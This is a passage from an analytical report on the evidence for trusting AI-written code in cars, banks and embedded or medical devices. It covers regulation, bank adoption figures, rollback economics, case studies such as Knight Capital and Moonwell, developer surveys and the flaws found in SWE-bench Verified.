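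Industry-wide figures are just as broad. CEO Magazyn Polska's *Sztuczna inteligencja w motoryzacji. AI przyspiesza rozwój samochodów* (2026) reports that 35% of carmakers and suppliers use AI agents and that the leaders have raised their engineers' productivity by 19%. Neither figure separates safety-critical work, such as brake software, from other uses, such as marketing copy. Tool vendors now promote agents for verification too. Electronic Design's *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), a November article from the tool maker TASKING, recommends them for safety-critical vehicle software, with a human in the loop.

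No carmaker appears to have said that AI wrote code for the brakes or steering of a car now on sale. GM comes closest, but its new system will not launch until 2028, on the Cadillac Escalade IQ. An autonomy team also writes a lot of code that never runs in a car, such as simulators, data pipelines and tools for training neural networks. If the code in the car were a tenth of the total, people could have written all of it and the 90% figure would still be correct.

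GM's job advertisement *Staff Product Manager AI Developer Productivity* suggests that AI writes some of the code in GM's cars. It describes AI as contributing significantly to the core codebase, and the job is to spread coding agents from advanced users to ordinary engineers within a safety-critical vehicle programme. A firm that wants to expand its use of a tool has probably been satisfied with it so far, so the advertisement is better evidence than a remark to investors. But GM's satisfaction depends on its checks as well as on the AI, as does the tool confidence level that ISO 26262 would assign.

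Barra said that GM simulates roughly 100 years of human driving every day and has begun supervised tests on roads in California and Michigan. If a year of driving means about an hour a day, GM simulates about 36,500 hours daily. American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or per 3 million hours at 30 miles an hour. To show with 95% confidence that its system does no worse, GM would need about 10 million simulated hours without a fatal crash, which would take nine months. That is feasible, unlike aviation's billion-hour target, but only if the simulator is realistic and the software stays the same.

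AI may also help decide whether GM's software passes. Another GM job advertisement, *AI Centric Release Automation Software Engineer*, calls for systems in which language models summarise test logs, group similar failures and suggest causes, and for "AI-informed pass/fail logic" in release decisions. Suppose a car brakes late in a simulated downpour, and the model groups this with 300 harmless failures caused by a known fault in the simulated rain. An engineer who reads only the group's summary would miss the late braking. If GM kept its existing release checks and used the model only to sort failures, the risk would be modest. If the model's verdict replaced an engineer's, GM would have dropped a check on software that AI had largely written, and outsiders would have much better evidence of how far it trusts AI.

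## Use in banks and financial markets

Finance is a useful comparison case because software failures can cost banks enormous sums, but no authority approves their code before it runs. Banks can also usually undo a faulty app change within minutes by restoring the old version. If approval rules are much of what keeps AI-written code out of cockpits, banks should be using AI coding tools far more widely than aircraft makers do, and banks' public statements suggest that they are.

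### The rules that apply to a bank's code

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how a bank changes its software but doesn't assess the quality of the code itself. The bank must record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to its systems. Detailed rules under the act also require that whoever approves a change be independent of whoever requests and implements it, and that the bank plan beforehand how to abort or reverse a change that goes wrong. These rules apply regardless of who or what wrote the code, so a coding agent may draft a change to the bank's ledger as long as the bank follows them. The agent's vendor would probably count as a technology provider under DORA, so the bank would also have to list the contract in a register.

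British supervisors ask banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest disruption that customers and markets could bear. The supervisors accept that software will fail and limit how long the failure lasts, which no regulator could do for flight controls.

Trading software faces stricter rules. Under EU law, a firm that trades by algorithm must test the algorithm away from the live market, have a designated person authorise its release, set limits in advance on the number and value of its orders, and be able to cancel all of its orders at once. But the person who authorises the release works for the firm, not the regulator.

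Banks also have long experience of checking mathematical models, but US regulators chose not to extend those checks to AI coding tools when they rewrote their guidance in April. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition covers a formula that predicts which borrowers will default, but not software that follows fixed rules without any such theory, as most payment and ledger code does. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

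The guidance therefore covers neither the coding agent nor the payment code it writes. But the default formula is still a model if the agent programs it, so the bank should have independent experts examine it and compare its predictions with real defaults. The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the excluded AI tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management, and that the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI.

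The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, filled part of the gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. By the same logic, a coding agent that proposes changes would need lighter controls than one that can release them, although the OCC's examples don't include software development. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors a bank may weigh when it grades a use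 of AI, and explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

Supervisors are nonetheless asking more questions. By June they had begun to raise AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A month later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described regulators as stepping up efforts to contain growing AI risks. So a bank that uses AI on its payment code can expect to explain that use to supervisors afterwards.

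### What large banks report

Several large banks have given coding tools to most or all of their developers.

| Bank | Who uses the tools | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | 30,000 to 40,000 developers | About 100,000 hours saved a week |
| Deutsche Bank | More than 15,000 developers | None given |
| Goldman Sachs | More than 12,000 developers | Three-month projects finished in two |
| JPMorgan Chase | Tens of thousands of engineers | 10 to 20% more productive, in 2025 |

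The reported numbers of developers are probably sound, but the reported effects are weaker evidence. Citi's *A stronger bank, built to perform* credits AI tools for 30,000 developers with better quality and about 100,000 hours of extra capacity a week. That is a little over three hours per developer, or about 8% of a 40-hour week, which is believable. But American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers* attributes the same 100,000 hours to 740,000 automated code reviews by one of the bank's tools. If those reviews were spread evenly over a year, each of the roughly 14,000 a week would have saved seven hours, which is longer than most reviews take. American Banker's *How Citi's CIO scaled AI to 182,000 workers* puts the count at 1.5 million reviews but still gives a saving of 100,000 hours a week, so the figure looks more like an estimate that Citi keeps repeating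 than a measurement.

JPMorgan's figure comes from its chief information officer, Lori Beer, in Reuters' *JPMorgan engineers’ efficiency jumps as much as 20% from using coding assistant* (2025), and describes an assistant the bank built itself, before it had today's coding agents. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was more cautious a year later, saying that the payoff from AI was difficult to measure, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*. He also said that the 150,000 employees who use the bank's internal language model each week report saving four hours a day. That would be half of a normal working day, so his caution seems wise.

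Goldman Sachs used to track how often its developers committed code (submitted changes to the shared codebase), but nobody could connect this to money. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, now points to projects that finish in two months instead of three, according to Constantin (2026), in *Goldman’s Marco Argenti*. He didn't say how many projects did so or compare them with projects that didn't use AI. Managers may also be choosing the projects that suit AI best. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, part of the coding gain didn't lead to more output, so a bank's figure for its programmers probably overstates the gain to the whole bank.

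Argenti also said that Goldman assumes its models will make mistakes and builds around that, so the bank's use of these models doesn't mean it trusts them.

None of these banks appears to have said how much AI-written code runs in its payment, trading or ledger systems. Some probably does, since a bank with 30,000 developers must have some of them working on those systems. But a bank could give the tools to every developer and still forbid their use in the ledger, so the number of developers with access doesn't show how much AI-written code these systems contain.

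In October, Goldman restricted its advanced AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank cited productivity and risk management. For months it had encouraged traders and bankers to build their own applications with tools such as Claude Code, and Argenti was still praising the practice in July. *Goldman Sachs* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises press reports that traders used the tools to monitor clients' trading and to model positions.

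The tools were the same for both groups, so the restriction is little evidence of how often the tools make mistakes. The groups differed in how likely someone was to catch a mistake. An engineer's change goes through review and testing, but a trader's home-made position model may go straight into use, and the trader may not be able to tell that it counts a hedge twice. Cornelißen finds the bank's reasons weak and thinks the real problem is with rules and training.

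Other banks have dealt with the same problem differently. BNY lets staff throughout the bank build with AI, but on a platform it controls, which now runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions. PYMNTS reports that the Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code and that Deutsche Bank holds its developers responsible for the code they commit. Speakers at an internal JPMorgan event argued that agents' autonomy and the controls on them have to grow together, according to the bank's *Key takeaways from Innovation Week 2026* (2026).

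### How rollback changes the sums

Banks can accept a tool that makes mistakes partly because they can limit the damage from each mistake. In a staged release, a firm gives a new version to a small share of customers, watches for errors and complaints, and then either expands the release or withdraws the version, which is called a rollback.

Suppose a change makes a bank wrongly decline some card payments, which costs $100,000 an hour if every customer has the new version. If the bank releases the change to everyone and takes five hours to notice, it loses $500,000. If it starts with 1% of customers, the fault costs $1,000 an hour. Fewer people complain, so the bank might take 20 hours to notice, but it loses only $20,000. For the hypothetical bank in the earlier adoption calculation, which lets a serious defect through in 0.05% of its changes, the expected loss per change falls from $250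 to $10.

The bank could also use this advantage to weaken its checks. With 5% of changes containing a serious defect, its reviews and tests could catch 75% of them instead of 99%, and the expected loss would return to $250. So rollback can substitute for review. When a bank drops a human review, an outsider should ask how easily it can reverse a bad change before concluding that the AI rarely makes mistakes.

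Staged release also helps the bank learn how often AI-written changes fail compared with human-written ones. If it rolls back two out of every 1,000 AI-written changes and three out of every 1,000 human-written ones, it has useful evidence about real failures within months, while a pump maker may wait years for the same amount of evidence.

This works only if a fault shows up quickly and the firm can undo its effects, which varies a good deal within one bank.

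| Code | When a fault would show | What the firm can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Screens in a mobile app | Within minutes | Nearly everything |
| Interest on savings | Perhaps only at an audit | The bank can recalculate and repay |
| Instant payments | Minutes to days | Only what recipients give back |
| Routing of stock orders | Within seconds | Almost nothing, because trades normally stand |

A rounding error that takes one cent a day from each of 20 million savers adds up to $18 million in 90 days. The bank can repay the money, but releasing the software to 1% of savers first would not have helped catch the error, because hardly anyone notices a missing cent.

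Wide use in banks is therefore good evidence that AI coding is worthwhile where firms can catch or reverse errors cheaply. Banks have much to lose, few rules require them to use AI coding, and large banks have kept expanding their use for two years or more. Their use is much weaker evidence about code that has to be right on release, such as the dose check in a drug pump. A pump maker could supply a new version to one hospital first and withdraw it within an hour if it was faulty, but that wouldn't undo an overdose.

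### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight Capital lost $460 million on 1 August 2012, even though it had staged its software release and rolled it back. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight wrote new code for the system that sent its orders to the market, in preparation for a new New York Stock Exchange trading programme for small investors. The code replaced Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

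Power Peg broke a large order into small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the large one was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself. Knight didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few of the system's eight servers at a time. They missed the eighth, and Knight had assigned nobody to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled orders with the flag correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, so the flag started Power Peg on those as well.

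The 212 small customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

The staging failed because Knight installed the new code on its servers over several days but began all the flagged orders at the same moment, so there was no small group on which to discover the fault. The rollback failed because the old version wasn't safe with the new orders. This can happen wherever a release changes the data as well as the program. If a bank's new ledger code stores amounts in cents and the old code expects dollars, restoring the old code could multiply every balance by 100.

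A hard limit would have worked better. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could block orders. If it had, the system could have stopped almost immediately, whatever the cause. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic limits, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under it. Such limits cap the loss from faulty code even when nobody can reverse the trades, which makes AI-written trading code less risky than it sounds. Similarly, a separate device can cap the flow from an infusion pump.

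Knight Capital's failure had little to do with who wrote the code. The new code worked on the seven servers that received it, so reviewers could have read every new line without finding the problem on the eighth. A coding agent might well reuse an old flag without knowing its history, as Knight's programmers did, but it could also search the whole codebase for other uses of the flag in seconds. A simple script could have confirmed that all eight servers held the same version. The larger risk from AI is probably that agents increase the number of releases, each of which gives a firm another chance to miss a server.

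### Failures linked to AI-written code

An investigator can blame an AI coding tool for a failure only after establishing that the tool wrote the faulty code and that this code caused the failure. No large bank appears to have published such a finding. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks must report the root causes of major incidents to their supervisors, but EU authorities publish only anonymised, aggregated information. Supervisors could therefore learn of a pattern long before outsiders do.

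The clearest public case comes from cryptocurrency, where code and its history are often open. In February 2026 the lending service Moonwell incurred about $1.8 million of bad debt after changing how it priced a token called cbETH. The price in dollars should have been the token's value in ether, about 1.12, multiplied by the dollar price of ether. The new setup left out the multiplication, so Moonwell valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Automated traders quickly repaid borrowers' debts and took the tokens pledged as security at that price.

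The security auditor Krum Pashov noted that the public record of the change named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. This shows that the model took part but doesn't establish that it made the mistake. People had approved the change before it went live. Like other logic errors, this one would probably have got past a static analyser, but a test that compared the result with the market price would have caught it. The loss was hard to reverse because nobody can simply cancel a transaction on a public blockchain.

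The evidence from most firms is weaker than this, because a developer can delete the line crediting an AI tool as co-author and a bank's code history is private. Public incidents therefore can't show whether AI-written changes fail more or less often than human-written ones.

### The outages of November 2026

On 16 November JPMorgan said that a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems. The bug delayed transactions for the bank's customers and for others sending money to related accounts, and unsettled the financial system until JPMorgan fixed it. Microsoft, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had failures within a week of one another, and many people suspected a cyberattack or AI.

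Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked to each other or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that its failure didn't stem from AI or agents. JPMorgan hadn't answered the reporters' questions, and its public description doesn't reveal who or what wrote the faulty code, so the bug is not evidence for or against AI coding.

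Microsoft's explanation shows a limit of staged release. The company traced part of its outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had started deploying in the summer. A server upgrade helped to expose the defect months later, in November. A bank that watches each change for a day or two would have judged the fix a success.

Grantham-Philips and colleagues found an indirect link to AI. AI tools had recently helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including at the NSA, didn't come back up as expected after this patching. The flaws that AI helped to find were real, and the failure came from the rushed changes that followed.

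Banks are also under pressure to install security patches quickly. In the week of JPMorgan's outage, a start-up called Calif said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, which many large banks use heavily, and US authorities urged organisations to install the update. Security patches are poorly suited to staged release. Google reported that attackers now use language models to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, so customers still waiting for the update become easier targets each day. If the patch breaks something, rolling it back reopens the flaw. A bank in that position has to either install a patch it hasn't fully tested or keep running code that attackers may already know how to exploit.

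## The barriers firms report

In anonymous surveys, employees can describe uses of AI coding tools that their employers keep quiet and explain why their employers hold back. Several software vendors have run such surveys among makers of embedded software, medical devices and cars, and academic researchers have asked engineers what stops them from using these tools.

### How many firms use AI

RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software, surveyed more than 200 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Black Duck (2025), which sells tools for finding security flaws, commissioned a survey of 785 development and security professionals in embedded software. Propel Software, which helps manufacturers manage their products, commissioned a survey that included 200 people at US medical device companies, as Today's Medical Developments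 reported. Perforce (2026), whose products include code analysers, surveyed 450 people in the car industry. QNX, which makes an operating system for cars, surveyed 1,100 car software developers, and SAE's *Survey* (2026) summarises the results.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | What respondents reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RunSafe Security | December 2025 | Over 200 embedded-systems professionals | Currently use AI tools in embedded development | 80.5% |
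| RunSafe Security | December 2025 | The same people | Have put AI-generated code into production systems | 83.5% |
| Black Duck | June 2025 | 785 embedded-software professionals | Organisation uses AI coding assistants | 89.3% |
| Propel | 2025 | 200 people at US medical device companies | Use AI in "product operations" | 24% |
| Perforce | March 2026 | 450 car-industry professionals | Implement AI in their vehicles | 71% |
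| QNX | October 2025 | 1,100 car software developers | Expect AI to play a "major role" in future software development | 91% |

Embedded-software firms appear to use AI more than three times as often as medical device makers, but each vendor asked a different question. If the infusion pump's maker used a chatbot to draft test reports while its engineers wrote all the code by hand, RunSafe would count the firm as a user, because RunSafe's definition covered documentation as well as code and testing, according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*. Propel probably would too, but Black Duck would not, because it asked about coding assistants.

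Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) describes 71% of respondents as implementing AI in their vehicles. For 24% of respondents, AI drives the vehicle's design, and for 47% it affects some components. The 71% would include a carmaker that put a neural network in the dashboard, even if people wrote every line of the car's code. But the press release describes the same 71% as using AI "in their product design", which most readers would take to mean that AI helps engineers do their work. Neither version gives the share of carmakers that let AI write code.

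The surveys also differ in who answered them. Propel's respondents across its four industries included staff in sales, marketing and supply chains, who may not know what the programmers use. Embedded software ranges from doorbells to ventilators, and many of Black Duck's respondents probably work on less critical products. Black Duck found that Python had overtaken C++ in some contexts, and Python is rarely used for software such as brake controllers. Answers also vary with seniority. In a March 2026 Black Duck survey of general software teams, 48% of top executives rated the quality of AI-generated code as excellent, but only 8% of technical contributors did.

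The sponsors have different commercial interests. RunSafe and Black Duck sell security products, and they reported high use and a lot of worry about security. Propel sells an AI product, and it reported that device makers lag behind other industries and are missing out. The sponsors chose the questions and which answers to publicise, though this doesn't make the figures false.

In RunSafe's survey, more respondents had put AI-generated code into production (83.5%) than were using AI (80.5%). The gap is only about six people, but sampling error can't explain it because the same people answered both questions. Some may have stopped using AI, or answered the production question for themselves and the usage question for their company. Help Net Security adds that 28% named testing as a use and 19% named code generation. Respondents were probably naming their main use, since 83.5% could hardly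 have AI-generated code in production if only 19% generated code with AI.

Even so, the survey is useful evidence of unannounced use. RunSafe reports that AI-generated code is already running in medical devices, vehicles, industrial control systems and energy infrastructure. Even if nine out of ten respondents who reported such code were mistaken or had a trivial script in mind, about 17 would still have AI-generated code in a working system. Makers are therefore probably silent about AI-written code more because they are reluctant to announce it than because they don't use it. But RunSafe counted limited cases as "production" and doesn't give integrity levels, so the code could run a ventilator's menu or control its valves.

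### Use despite a ban

A quarter of the organisations in Black Duck's embedded survey prohibit AI coding assistants, and 75% of those admit that developers use them anyway. (Black Duck's lead researcher put the second figure at about 70% in an interview.) Developers therefore use the assistants against policy at about 18% of all the organisations surveyed. The survey's answers are roughly consistent, because if 75% of organisations allow the assistants and 89% use them, at least 14% must be using them against policy.

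| Out of 100 organisations | Developers use AI assistants | No known use |
|---|---|---|
| Policy allows them | 71 | 4 |
| Policy forbids them | 18 | 7 |

A ban lowers the share of organisations with some use of AI coding tools from about 95% to about 72%, a fairly weak effect for a ban. Counting every ban as a refusal would give 25 refusals in 100 organisations, but only 11 have no known use. Of those 11, only the four that were free to use the tools provide much evidence about reliability, and some of the four may have had no need for them.

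Managers or lawyers write a firm's policy, and developers may not follow it. When developers use AI tools against policy, it shows that they find the tools useful enough to risk trouble at work, but not that the code is safe. It also doesn't show how much they use the tools, because one engineer asking a chatbot to explain an error message would be enough for a yes answer.

Firms often ban AI tools for reasons other than bad code. For *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 109 developers in mid-2025, most of them in Germany. Interviewees from larger companies described strict rules on where data may go, which prohibit public language models and limit staff to internal tools. The study also cites earlier research in which German organisations responded to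 regulatory pressure with restrictive policies, without considering how their staff worked.

Using an AI tool against a firm's rules is probably more dangerous than using the same tool with permission. If a pump engineer secretly has a model write the dose check, her reviewer will assume that an experienced colleague has considered what happens if the table of limits is corrupted, and won't look for the mistakes AI typically makes. The firm's checks may therefore catch a smaller share of defects than if it allowed the tool and recorded its use.

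Bans seem to be much rarer in general software than in embedded software. In Black Duck's March 2026 survey of 831 software professionals, 1% said they didn't use AI assistants because their organisation didn't allow it, against about 7% in the embedded survey. Another 2% were allowed to use them but didn't. Different research firms ran the two surveys nine months apart, so some of the difference may be due to time or wording.

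### What engineers at four companies described

*Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) investigates why firms hesitate to use AI, which a survey with fixed answers can't explain. Sun and Staron, of Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, held group interviews followed by a structured brainstorming session with ten senior experts. The experts came from four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery that were evaluating AI for embedded software.

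The study identified eleven emerging practices and fourteen challenges. In one practice, companies let the AI compile its own code and correct the errors. One participant said that access to the compiler made a model much better. Companies also use AI to write unit tests, store shared instructions for the AI under version control, and keep an engineer in charge of the result. They write code comments and documents in a more structured form so that a model can follow them.

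The challenges are more useful for judging what adoption reveals about reliability. They divide fairly well into those that would go away if AI made fewer errors and those that would not. A firm that cites the first kind is providing evidence about the tool. A firm that cites the second kind might refuse even a nearly perfect tool for the same reason.

| Would the barrier fall if AI made fewer errors? | Challenges that Sun and Staron identified |
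|---|---|
| Largely | Developers' scepticism about AI and fear for their roles |
| Only in part, because the firm lacks evidence | No process for certifying AI-generated work; output that varies between runs; no record of prompts and model versions; traceability over product lives of ten years or more; vendors that can change a model; demands for auditability; unsettled regulation |
| No | Unclear ownership and licensing of the code; little incentive to experiment; missing skills; uneven adoption between teams; departments that don't share what they learn; leaders who want AI but give teams no mandate |

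That puts one challenge in the first group, seven in the second and six in the third. The one in the first group only half belongs there, because better models would reduce doubts about reliability but would probably increase engineers' fear for their jobs.

Wrong code isn't listed as a separate challenge among the fourteen, though the models did make mistakes. A participant from the machinery company said that developers can't just take the code and need to rewrite it, but Sun and Staron list this remark under the practice of human supervision. These engineers expect to check everything, so they may see bad drafts as normal work. The researchers also set out to study predictable behaviour, reliability and traceability, which would have steered the conversation towards evidence. With ten participants who already work on AI projects, the study can show which barriers exist but not how common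 each one is.

### Keeping a model for ten years

A participant from the electronics company said that engineers can store a ten-year-old compiler alongside the code, but can't store a language model in the same way. This matters when firms maintain old products. If a carmaker finds a fault in a ten-year-old brake controller, its engineers change one line and rebuild the program with the original compiler, because a newer one might change every instruction. The rest of the program then stays the same, so they need to re-examine only what the change affects.

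A carmaker that uses a language model only to write code keeps the source code its engineers accepted, and can rebuild the program from it long after the vendor has withdrawn the model. So if the engineers fully checked the code, losing the model does little harm.

The worry is better founded in two other situations. First, some firms may come to treat the prompts as the real source and regenerate the code for each release, so a new model could change every function at once. Sun and Staron suggest that reproducibility may then have to mean that the new code does the same job under fixed constraints, not that it is identical. Second, a firm may rely on an AI reviewer's verdict. If an auditor asks years later why the firm trusted it, the firm may need the same version of the model to repeat the review.

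The lack of a certification process is a similar barrier. The electronics company also said it needed to certify its AI agents but didn't know how while the models kept changing. Firms that check all the output don't normally have to qualify the tool, so a firm that cites this barrier may have misunderstood the rules or may want to drop some checks. Fewer errors would help such a firm only if it could also prove that errors were rare.

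### Confidentiality, copyright and skills

A carmaker that uses an externally hosted AI model sends its private source code to another company's servers, however reliable the model is. The machinery company in Sun and Staron's study blocks access to external AI tools. Felder and colleagues found that smaller firms also worry about leaks but often can't afford to run a model themselves. The 109 developers in their study rated the severity of privacy and security concerns at 3.1 out of 5 on average, but they were split between those who were very concerned and those who weren't, with few in between. One possible explanation is that concern depends mostly on whose code a developer works on.

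Copyright is a similar barrier. A participant from the communications company said the firm had to be careful because it didn't know who owned the generated code, and better code wouldn't settle that question. Developers at the electronics company hesitated to try the tools because learning them temporarily lowered their productivity figures.

Improvements in AI can still make adoption worthwhile for firms even when they don't remove the barriers. If a more capable tool saves enough engineering time, a firm will pay for a private server or a lawyer's opinion.

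"Security" is the hardest answer to classify because it covers two different barriers. In RunSafe's survey, 53% named security as their top concern with AI-generated code. This mostly means that the code might contain flaws, so the concern would shrink if models made fewer of them. A firm that refuses to send its code to an AI company is also worried about security, but its worry is a leak, and that risk doesn't depend on how well the model writes code.

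Some concerns that look like barriers to AI coding are about other uses of AI. *Code Quality and Safety Drive AI Vehicle Development* (ITS Digest, 2025) reports that 54% of Perforce's respondents worry about the safety of AI, up from 49% in the previous edition, but their concern was specifically about decisions made by AI in self-driving cars.

### How common each kind of barrier is

*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) comes closest to counting the barriers. It surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025, about 80% of whom used generative AI for their work. In their own words, 38 non-users explained why they didn't use it, and 130 users described the challenges they faced. *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development* (2025), a pilot survey in the IT sector, had respondents choose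 from a list instead.

| Who answered | Depends on errors | Depends on evidence or rules | Independent of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 non-users, in their own words | Weak capabilities or mistrust, 19% | Regulation or company policy, 10% | No skills or time, 23%; no need, 21%; unaware of the tools, 10% |
| 130 users, in their own words | Wrong output, 48%; work of reviewing it, 26% | Inconsistent output, 4% | Difficulty writing prompts, 31%; copyright, under 2% |
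| IT sector, from a list | Poor AI performance, 10% | Regulatory compliance, 58% | Skills shortage, 21%; cost, 18% |

People could give several answers, so the percentages within each group can't be added together. The table leaves out the 13% of non-users who cited security, because they could have meant flawed code or leaked code.

Users complain about wrong output far more often than non-users do, partly because people who have never used a tool can't have seen it fail. But the 48% who reported wrong output still use the tools, so for them errors are a drawback and not a barrier. In Black Duck's March 2026 survey, 51% of respondents who were extremely concerned that AI would introduce security flaws used it for more than half of their new code, compared with 41% of all respondents. Perhaps heavy use leads people to notice more flaws. Whatever the reason, strong stated concern doesn't mean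 that a firm is limiting its use of AI.

How the question is asked matters just as much. Regulatory compliance came up in 58% of answers when it was on a list, but only about 2% of users in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* raised legal or audit compliance unprompted. The wording of the options matters too. In the IT survey, the most common concern was hallucination, meaning that a model invents things, while "insufficient AI performance" was the least common, at 10%. Yet hallucination is a kind of poor performance, as when a model calls a function that doesn't exist. The same survey can therefore support the claim that errors are the main barrier or that they hardly matter.

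The samples are also small. The 19% of non-users who doubted the tools were seven people. Even if the 38 non-users were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 33%. The study reports ranges less than one percentage point wide, but states that they describe variation within its own sample. The researchers found participants through their contacts and LinkedIn, and the largest groups worked in software and financial services.

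Felder and colleagues asked about severity instead of frequency, and the scores were close. Invented facts scored 3.4 out of 5, limited awareness of the codebase 3.3 and outdated information 3.2, just above privacy and security. Better tools should reduce the first three problems. Their scores would probably be lower now, because agents that search a whole codebase have improved a lot since the survey closed in August 2025.

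Newer surveys suggest that reviewing AI's work has become a more common complaint. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports that AI writes 65% of committed code and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. Black Duck's respondents in March 2026 named manual review (52%), security testing (51%) and reworking the code (48%) as the main bottlenecks. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a similar shift towards debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Each sponsor sells a product that addresses the problem its survey found, but their findings are consistent with the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found in firms' work records.

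The review burden depends only partly on how many errors the AI makes. A web company could review less code if the AI made fewer mistakes, but an avionics supplier has to review level A code no matter how good its author is. So a complaint about review is stronger evidence of unreliable tools when it comes from a web company.

The data support only a rough count. Perhaps one in five people who don't use AI give errors as a reason, and lack of time, skills or need is more common. Among users, the most common barriers are errors and the work of finding them. The only detailed data on safety-critical software come from Sun and Staron's ten experts, who talked mostly about evidence and organisation. None of these surveys asked safety-critical firms that were free to use AI why they had decided against it. Black Duck's figures imply that about 30 of its 785 respondents worked at such firms, and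 their reasons would be better evidence about AI's reliability than all the bans.

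## Coding benchmarks and their trends

A coding benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the answers the same way. Lawyers, managers and secretive customers don't influence the results, which are usually available within weeks of a model's release. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, which has proved surprisingly hard for code.

### What a pass on SWE-bench Verified means

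For about 18 months the standard measure of AI coding was SWE-bench Verified, the 500 problems on which Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents ten times each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the scoring works and why the company stopped using the benchmark. Each problem is a bug report or request that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the change didn't break anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

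Suppose the benchmark included the infusion pump's code and a report that the motor starts at 10.1 millilitres an hour when the limit is 10. The first set of tests would request 10.1 and check that the motor stays off, and the second would check that it still starts at 10.0. A fix that handled both rates but accepted a corrupted table of limits as valid would pass unless somebody had written a test for that. A pass is evidence only about the faults the test writers thought of, so a benchmark score can't be converted into p, the chance that a change contains a serious defect.

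The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many faulty problems. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, kept 500, and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

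Some tests were too narrow. In one problem from Pylint, a code-checking program, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests were too broad. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other faults.

The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If the rest were sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84%, so the best models had nearly reached the ceiling. Epoch AI estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95%. On OpenAI's figures, flawed problems would account for a growing share of failures as models improve, from roughly a quarter for a model that scores 40% to about four fifths for one that scores 80%.

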